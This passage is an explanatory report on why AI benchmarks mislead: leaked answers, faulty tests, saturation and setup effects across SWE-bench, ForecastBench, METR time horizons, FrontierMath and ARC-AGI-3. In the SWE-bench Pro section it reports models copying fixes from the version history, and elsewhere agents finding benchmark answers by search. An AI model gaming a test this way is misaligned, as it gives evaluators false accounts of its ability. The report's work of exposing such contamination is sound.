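In a task from the code checker Pylint, for example, the tests require a function named "get_annotation". The issue never mentions that name, so a correct repair that uses a different one fails. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers' change fixed three issues at once. The model receives a description of only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

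The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that o3 struggled with, where faults would be expected to be most common. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, but OpenAI left 362 of the benchmark's tasks unaudited. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%. Grading errors can also raise a model's score. Researchers who repaired SWE-bench's test-log parser found that it had counted 79 wrong patches as correct on Verified.

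OpenAI then tested whether models had memorised the answers. GPT-5 received each task's description, gold patch and tests, and prompted three models from different companies for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a Django bug from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the changed code. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the task and the fix from the task's ID alone.

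These results differ from the failed attempts to make commercial models reproduce PrimeVul, the vulnerability dataset. This may be because SWE-bench has circulated far more widely and GPT-5 could adapt its questions. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed parts of them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI published examples but didn't report how many tasks each model had memorized. The examples prove that all three models had trained on some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

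### How much each fault could change the score

Unfair tests lower the score of a model that relies only on the issue and the code. If such a model failed all 82 faulty tasks and solved everything else, it would reach

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The top score of 80.9% was only 2.7 points below that ceiling. But the ceiling is not strict, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a Django option that the issue did not specify. GPT-5.2 mentioned the option in its written reasoning, along with the approximate version of Django that introduced it. This information came out after the code in the task was written.

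Unfair tests make leaked knowledge more useful, because a model that has memorized the project's later development can supply the names and features the tests expect. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score, but this is only a rough estimate of what the model gained from memorization, because some of its answers may have been guesses and memorization can help on fair tasks too.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects to estimate more directly how much familiarity with them helps models. Their software reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, changed the order of functions within files and rewrote some code near the bug without changing what it did. In Django, for instance, "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". The bug and the tests stayed the same, and all the models used the same simple agent program.

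| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop on all 500 would probably be smaller. For the other three models, Chen and colleagues also tested each change separately. Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. The agents also searched much longer. DeepSeek-v4-Flash averaged 100 actions per task, up from 46. For the two models analysed in detail, most of the additional actions went into finding the right place in the code.

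The drops measure more than leakage, because renaming everything in Django also prevents the model from using ordinary knowledge of Django, which a human programmer would be expected to use. A disguised project could also be harder to work with. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This result is reassuring but not conclusive. On Verified, the model lost about a quarter of its successes. The same proportion here would be four or five tasks, and chance could hide a loss of that size.

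Saturation makes the differences between the best models too small to interpret, though unlike leakage and bad tests, it does not raise or lower any model's score. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a 95% margin of error of 3.5 points either way, although comparing two models task by task narrows this somewhat. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing setup alone can shift results on such benchmarks by more than the few points that often separate the leading models.

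Familiarity may have added about 6 to 11 points to the scores of the three models tested on the full benchmark, while faulty tests could lower the score of a model without leaked knowledge by up to 16 points. These errors work in opposite directions, and the same memory that inflates a score also helps a model pass the faulty tests. Nobody can therefore recover a true score by subtracting a fixed amount from the published one.

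### Benchmarks that keep adding tasks

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live address leakage by continually collecting new issues, much as LiveCodeBench does with contest problems. This takes more work for software repair because every task needs a working copy of an entire project. Badertdinov said in a talk at the 2026 AI Engineer conference in Europe that SWE-rebench's environments are roughly one to ten gigabytes each. SWE-bench-Live automates the setup with an agent that finds a project's installation instructions, installs its dependencies, builds it and checks that its tests run.

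The same model can score far lower on the newer tasks. With the same agent program, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of Verified but only 17.3% of the 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, a gap of 29.5 points. Memorisation does not explain the whole gap, because 18.3 points remained when Chen and colleagues disguised both sets of tasks (35.6% against 17.3%). The newer tasks are probably harder for other reasons, such as less familiar projects or more demanding bugs.

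Continuously updated benchmarks may also be less fair. SWE-rebench, like SWE-bench, grades an agent with the tests that developers wrote for their own fix, and even in a recent task those tests can require a function name that the task description never mentions. The sets are also small, and a score of 17.3% on 110 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also consider these benchmarks too small, and the types of issue they cover too limited, to represent the full range of real repair work.

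In September 2026, Chen and colleagues could still use SWE-rebench for tasks their model could not have seen. But the March tasks predate GPT-6 Astra's training cutoff, so testing that model requires newer ones.

### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, which had commissioned the GSM1k problems, published some of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro and held others back. The public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's page *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The commentary *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* gives a total of 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, which would leave 1,134 outside the public part. Pro's tasks are longer than those in Verified, and some come from private code that should not be in any web crawl.

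OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified. With its interrogation method, OpenAI had found some leaked material in Pro too, but less often than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety also adopted Pro for its public dashboard, because leading models were approaching the maximum score on Verified.

Scores on the new benchmark were much lower at first. *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% on Verified and 45.9% on Pro, and concludes that half of the model's apparent skill was leakage. The comparison cannot support that conclusion because Pro's developers set out to make the tasks harder. The disguise experiment, which kept the tasks the same, found much smaller drops in score.

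Pro's advantage did not last long. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported in July 2026 that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company had audited the benchmark in the meantime. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently and classified 249 (34.1%) as broken.

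Many of the faults were of the kinds OpenAI had found in Verified, such as tests that demand unstated details. Other tests let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers gave this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

The audit also gives reason to doubt the top score. If about 30% of the tasks were impossible to solve fairly, no model should get much above 70% without outside help, yet the best had reached 80.3%. Lenient tests explain part of the excess, and models can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. Looking up the fixes may also explain some of it, since Opus 4.8's score dropped to 73.0% in Jain's experiment once it could no longer do so. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test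 is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying fixes from the version history. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months after making it.

No single benchmark had clearly replaced SWE-bench Verified by late 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still publishes results for 484 of the 500 tasks, without the later version history, but labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch made major improvements to its agent program in February 2026, so a higher score after that date may partly reflect better elicitation. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks for testing models, rather than adapting old bug reports.

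Some companies now test models on private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents tasks from commercial software that the company licensed for the benchmark. The best system, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Anthropic's coding tool, solved 38.8% in September 2026. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so replacing two or three could change the results considerably.

Keeping the tasks private also prevents outsiders from finding the kind of faults that OpenAI found in Verified and Pro. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its checks for leakage, the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. The operator of a private benchmark could publish most of this, but revealing the hidden requirements would give away part of the answers.

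## Forecasting questions whose answers do not yet exist

A question about the future does not have to be kept secret, whereas a private test is protected only until somebody leaks the answers. If a model has to estimate today how likely a bill is to pass by March, the answer is not in its training data or on any website. Live forecasting is therefore the strictest time-aware test. The organisers do not need to know the model's training cutoff, as long as they record its forecast before the event.

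### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark made up entirely of questions whose answers do not yet exist. Every night, its software collects new questions from nine sources. Four are platforms where people forecast or bet on events: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other five are databases, whose data the software uses to fill in question templates. One resulting question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date.

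In ForecastBench's original design, the organisers drew 1,000 questions every two weeks and gave developers 24 hours to submit forecasts. For each database question, developers submitted forecasts for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. A market question has a single forecast and can stay open for years. Until the outcome is known, ForecastBench compares the forecast with the platform's latest crowd forecast, so early scores partly measure agreement with other forecasters.

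The benchmark uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A model that gives the bill a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If the bill's true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.30. But scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. For events that happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who always answers 5% averages 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual cases.

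To compare language models with people, Karger and colleagues gave 200 questions from July 2024 to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters' median forecasts scored 0.096 and the public's 0.121. The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, but it was given the crowd's forecasts on the market questions. The best model without them scored 0.136.

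### The human comparison in 2026

Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' scores. Cassi's system, which searches for current information and combines several models, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

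However, the superforecasters had not answered the same questions as the newer systems. Their forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute used a statistical adjustment to compare the two. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures improving machines against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but the objection is sound, and the institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

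A live test also doesn't stop a model from copying other people's forecasts. ForecastBench's market questions come with the market's price, which serves as a crowd forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, calculated the score a forecaster would get by repeating that price. On the site's current index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50, that forecaster would get 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons.

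On market questions, ForecastBench's own baseline models had a median score of 51.5 without the market price in the prompt and 68.1 with it. Nearly all of their apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the price, and repeating it unchanged would have scored higher.

The index itself drifts. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The site rescales scores by the average difficulty of its market questions, and the newer questions were harder. Comparing Cassi's August score with the superforecasters' April score would have put the humans ahead by almost four points.

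Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer the same live questions as the AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the score of a team of the ten best bots against the professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
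| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that either side was better (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The Metaculus results are better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's because both sides forecast the same events. However, the results apply to a team of the best bots, not to AI forecasters generally.

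### Backtesting and what leaks into it

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often backtest instead. They ask about events that have already happened and try to restrict the system to information from before a chosen date. Some earlier claims that AI had caught up with superforecasters rested on backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved. Its developers also ran a live test, but 64 markets were too few to tell whether the system or the market was more accurate.

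In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues explain how later information gets into backtests, for example through search engines. Google can limit results to pages from before a given date, but it may have the wrong date for a page, or the page may have changed since.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return later information. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, the study searched Google for pages dated before the question opened. A third of the 38,879 pages contained later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave a strong clue to the outcome, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. These percentages are approximate, because a language model judged the pages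 and matched human reviewers exactly on only 76% of a sample.

One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database from 2017 that its owners kept updating through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose sidebar of related stories included one about a launch in December 2023.

El Lahib and colleagues then had the open model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page with the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with only the pages that leaked strong clues or the answer. Clean search results barely helped, so a researcher could easily mistake leakage for the benefit of search. The drop to 0.108 is larger than a typical backtest would show, since the experiment used only questions with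 leaked answers and removed the dozens of clean pages that would normally surround the leaks.

Filtering the results helps, but some leaks remain. *OracleProto* (2026), a backtesting system with its own filter, still let through later facts in 137 of 10,000 sampled results, or 1.37%. If leaks were spread evenly, a system that read 50 results per question would meet at least one on

1 − 0.9863⁵⁰ ≈ 0.50

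or half of the questions. The real share is probably lower, because leaks tend to cluster around particular events, and many of the leaked facts may have no bearing on the question.

Filtering individual pages cannot remove leakage that comes from how a search engine ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. The pages may really predate the cutoff, but today's search engine probably ranks them highly because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

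The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question for a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so "no" is the only answer that could be known by 2025. A model that knows the date of the backtest can deduce this without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another allowed this kind of deduction. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could already be known.

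Questions written from news reports after the event have a related fault. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so a question can hint at its own answer. One such dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which hardly anyone would think to ask beforehand. Simple classifiers got more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions right by exploiting such hints.

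Switching off search does not solve the problem if the model's training data includes events after its stated cutoff. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, and by default it answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it described the presidents' meeting of November 15. The answer may have been a guess, since in October the press had discussed a November visit. Paleka and colleagues still advise leaving a few months between the cutoff and the first test question.

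### Eleven models before and after their cutoffs

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) shows how much a backtest can depend on the training cutoff. Douven asked 15 models, without web search, to judge 208 yes-or-no questions from Manifold that resolved between June 2024 and March 2026. Eleven had cutoffs late enough that their training data could have included some of the outcomes. All eleven were more accurate on the questions resolved before their cutoffs, by 0.05 to 0.26. The table shows five of them, with the number of questions in brackets.

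| Model | Cutoff | Accuracy before cutoff | Accuracy after cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | September 2024 | 0.778 (27) | 0.514 (181) | 0.264 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.699 (156) | 0.442 (52) | 0.256 |
| Gemini Pro | January 2025 | 0.747 (91) | 0.545 (112) | 0.203 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | September 2024 | 0.556 (27) | 0.398 (181) | 0.158 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | September 2024 | 0.630 (27) | 0.580 (181) | 0.050 |

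GPT-5.4 Mini's difference could easily be due to chance, since only 27 of its questions resolved before the cutoff. The differences for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are about three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

A more serious possibility is that the later questions were harder. Douven's best evidence against this comes from five small models, most of which had cutoffs before nearly all the questions resolved. He compared all 208 questions with a clean set of 94 that resolved after every model's cutoff. The small models' averaged forecasts had a Brier score of 0.345 on the full set and 0.340 on the clean one, so the later questions were no harder for them. The averaged forecasts of the ten larger models worsened from 0.254 to 0.312. Subtracting the small models' change from the larger models' change, much as Zhang and Stadie did with programming problems,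 gives a gap of 0.063 that greater difficulty does not explain.

The small models are a poor control, though, because they did worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, and a model with little idea of the answers may do equally badly on easy and hard questions. Douven also repeated the comparison using only the 48 clean questions from the original 208, and the larger models' lead still shrank, from 35.8% to 13.4%. This rules out the 46 questions he had added as the main cause, but the other 48 could also be harder than the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie also found that a model's forecasts get worse after its cutoff even without leakage. Leaked outcomes probably explain a good part of the largest differences, but 0.26 does not measure leakage alone.

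The models' ranking also changed, with a rank correlation of only 0.53 between the full and clean sets. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. As with the ImageNet classifiers, harder questions alone should have left the order roughly unchanged. But the clean set has only 94 questions, so the margin of error on a model's accuracy is about 10 percentage points, and even two clean sets of that size would produce somewhat different rankings. Douven considers the clean set too small to rank individual models reliably.

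### Finding a benchmark's answers during the test

Web search can also spoil tests that don't involve forecasting. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the agent Tongyi Deep Research on questions from six public medical benchmarks and recorded every page it opened. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the agent found a page with the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another exam.

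Blocking all web search lowered Tongyi's MedMCQA score from 87.3% to 72.5%. As with the coding agents on SWE-bench Pro, this drop of about 15 points may overstate the leakage, because the agent also lost legitimate information. Suppose it would have solved 72.5% of the 507 questions unaided and solved 97.5% once it had found the answers. The leaked answers would then account for

(507 / 2,089) × (97.5 − 72.5) ≈ 6 points

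of the 15. The calculation assumes that these questions were as hard as the rest.

Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general benchmark. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those where its searches turned up no suspicious sites. But it found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may come from partial clues or differences in difficulty. On MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the questions without suspicious sites than on the full set, perhaps because it searched more when a question was hard.

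Blocking known benchmark sites would leave more of the legitimate information available, but copies of exam questions also circulate on forums and study sites. Wang and colleagues recommend testing agents in an isolated environment, publishing the agents' search records and restricting access to the test questions. None of these precautions is needed to keep an agent from finding the answer to an unresolved forecasting question, because that answer does not yet exist.

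### What live forecasting costs

The main drawback of these questions is that they can take years to resolve. Superforecasters answered 90 market questions for ForecastBench in July 2024, and by August 2026 only 57 had resolved. The benchmark publishes a preliminary ranking about ten days after a system's first forecasts, based only on database questions, but these early results can be misleading. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary ranking in March 2026, but three had dropped below by April as more questions resolved. New systems have to wait 50 days to appear on the main ranking.

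There are also too few resolved questions to tell good forecasters apart. On 57 market questions, the superforecasters' Brier scores beat the market's by an average of 0.017, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.035. Halving the width of that interval would require about four times as many questions.

Even a large set of questions can contain less information than its size suggests, because one event may decide many answers. Paleka and colleagues consider forecasts made in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. A model that treated one candidate's victory as certain would do very well on many questions if it was right and very badly if it was wrong. When many models are compared, the one with the best score may have made a lucky bet. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, which further lengthens the wait for results.

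Developers keep replacing their models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three-year forecasts from July 2024 can be scored in July 2027, and its ten-year forecasts in 2034. These will still be uncontaminated tests of that model, but by then few people will be deciding whether to use it.

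## Capability tests that models outgrew

Keeping a test secret prevents leakage, but the test still saturates once the best systems can solve nearly all of it. In 2026 this happened to three tests built to be difficult. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began to run out of tasks that were long enough. Scores on a set of very hard mathematics problems rose from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months, and scores on a collection of unfamiliar games rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months.

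### Difficulty measured in human time

A percentage score means little outside its own test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed measuring models by the time a skilled person needs for a task, a unit that could outlast any one set of tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are. It is commonly misread as how long the model works, which is usually much shorter, since AI agents tend to finish several times faster than people.

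The study used 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Most of the rest were software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, and seven were machine learning projects of eight hours each. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, though the researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

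Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 1. On an eight-hour task, t/h is 4 and the chance of success is 1/5, or 20%. On a 30-minute task, t/h is 1/4 and the chance is 80%, so the model's 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

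Actual results are less smooth. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In the 2025 study, horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at about the same rate.

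The human times come from people new to the project. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours could therefore take someone who knows the code well 7 to 24 minutes.

### New tasks, new estimates

By late 2025, the strongest models failed few of these tasks. In January, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of them. The table shows how the estimates changed for six models.

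| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | 95% interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 6.9. This difference came mostly from the change of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

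The additional long tasks made the estimates more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But in its February progress report, METR (2026) called the enlarged suite nearly saturated too.

### Beyond the longest tasks

METR's tasks are too short to measure the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 reliably. METR first estimated it at about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and lowered this to about 12 hours in March after finding a mistake in the curve fitting. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The longest task in the suite takes no more than 30 hours, so the part of the interval above that is extrapolated.

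The curve needs failures to show where it comes down. If a model solved every task, the formula would fit better and better as h increased, and the best estimate would be infinite. With only a few failures, the estimate depends heavily on which tasks are included and on the choice of curve. In a March analysis, METR (2026) tried several alternatives:

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
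| Leave out the public tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7.2 |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

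In the second row, better performance produces a lower score because of how the curve is fitted. Occasional failures on very easy tasks force the curve to slope gently, and without them it can be steeper and cross 50% sooner.

A handful of eight-hour machine learning tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, account for almost all of the drop in the first row and changed the estimate by nearly five hours. These tasks are public, so Opus 4.6 could have been trained on them, but Anthropic told METR that it was not. Because of this, and because Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks of this kind, METR considers the scores legitimate.

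The growth rate is more certain than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But METR's change of tasks in January had shortened the doubling time for recent models by about a fifth, so the trend depends more on the choice of tasks than on how the human times are treated.

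In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert reports the model's time horizon as at least 16 hours. By then, the suite could still show that a model was very capable, but it could not reliably measure the differences between the most capable models.

In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours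 for the end of 2026, but by early March considered that much too low.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its most difficult part. The best score at Tier 4's launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, in each of two runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the two runs together solved eight different problems. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

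These scores do not all come from the same problems. Epoch found faults affecting two Tier 4 problems in January 2026 and released a second version of the benchmark in June. According to systems-analysis.ru, the new Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, and the main scores use only the 41 private ones. A model that solves 40 of those 41 scores 97.6%. Each problem is now worth 2.4 percentage points, so a difference of one problem could make two top models appear noticeably different.

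Leaked answers probably don't explain the rise. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the older Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. If that access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the 28, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the held-back problems. The difference is not statistically significant, and the held-back problems may have been easier. There is no comparable breakdown here for GPT-6 Astra, but by then models had also begun to solve open problems in mathematics, which had no known solutions to leak.

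### ARC-AGI-3 and the setup around the model

A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, software and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do. An unusually clear example is ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the rules. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%.

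ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with a setup adapted to its provider. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

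The gap remained in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Fable 5.2 therefore leads when both models use the standard setup, although GPT-6.2 Astra has the only perfect score.

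Which result to use depends on the question. The standard setup tests every model under the same conditions, but it may lack something that a particular model was trained to rely on. The adapted setup is closer to what OpenAI's customers can get from the model. Comparing one company's adapted result with another's standard result would be a mistake. Anyone assessing whether a model can do something dangerous needs the higher of the two results.

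Smaller changes, such as new testing software, can also affect results. When METR replaced its software in January, it ran five models on the old tasks with both versions. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6.0 with the new, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both had significantly higher success rates with the old software, while the other three models showed no significant difference. METR now tries out prompts and tools on a small set of tasks before each full test, and checks whether the model had a large enough token budget.

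Two honest reports can disagree because their setups differ. OpenAI's own FrontierMath results differed from Epoch AI's, and Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more powerful software, allowed more computing time, or tested on a different subset of the problems.

### How long a test lasts

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. FrontierMath Tier 4 took fourteen months, SWE-bench Verified was losing its value after about eighteen, and ARC-AGI-3 took eight, even counting saturation only from the first perfect score. These cases are well known partly because they happened so fast, so they do not show how long a benchmark typically lasts.

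Keeping items private did not prevent models from outgrowing the tests described here. About 85% of METR's tasks were private when its suite approached saturation, and nearly all FrontierMath problems were private too. Without public versions of equal difficulty for comparison, nobody can tell whether privacy delayed saturation by some months.

According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, are faulty, which makes it nearly impossible to score much above 93% honestly. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and differences that small could be noise.

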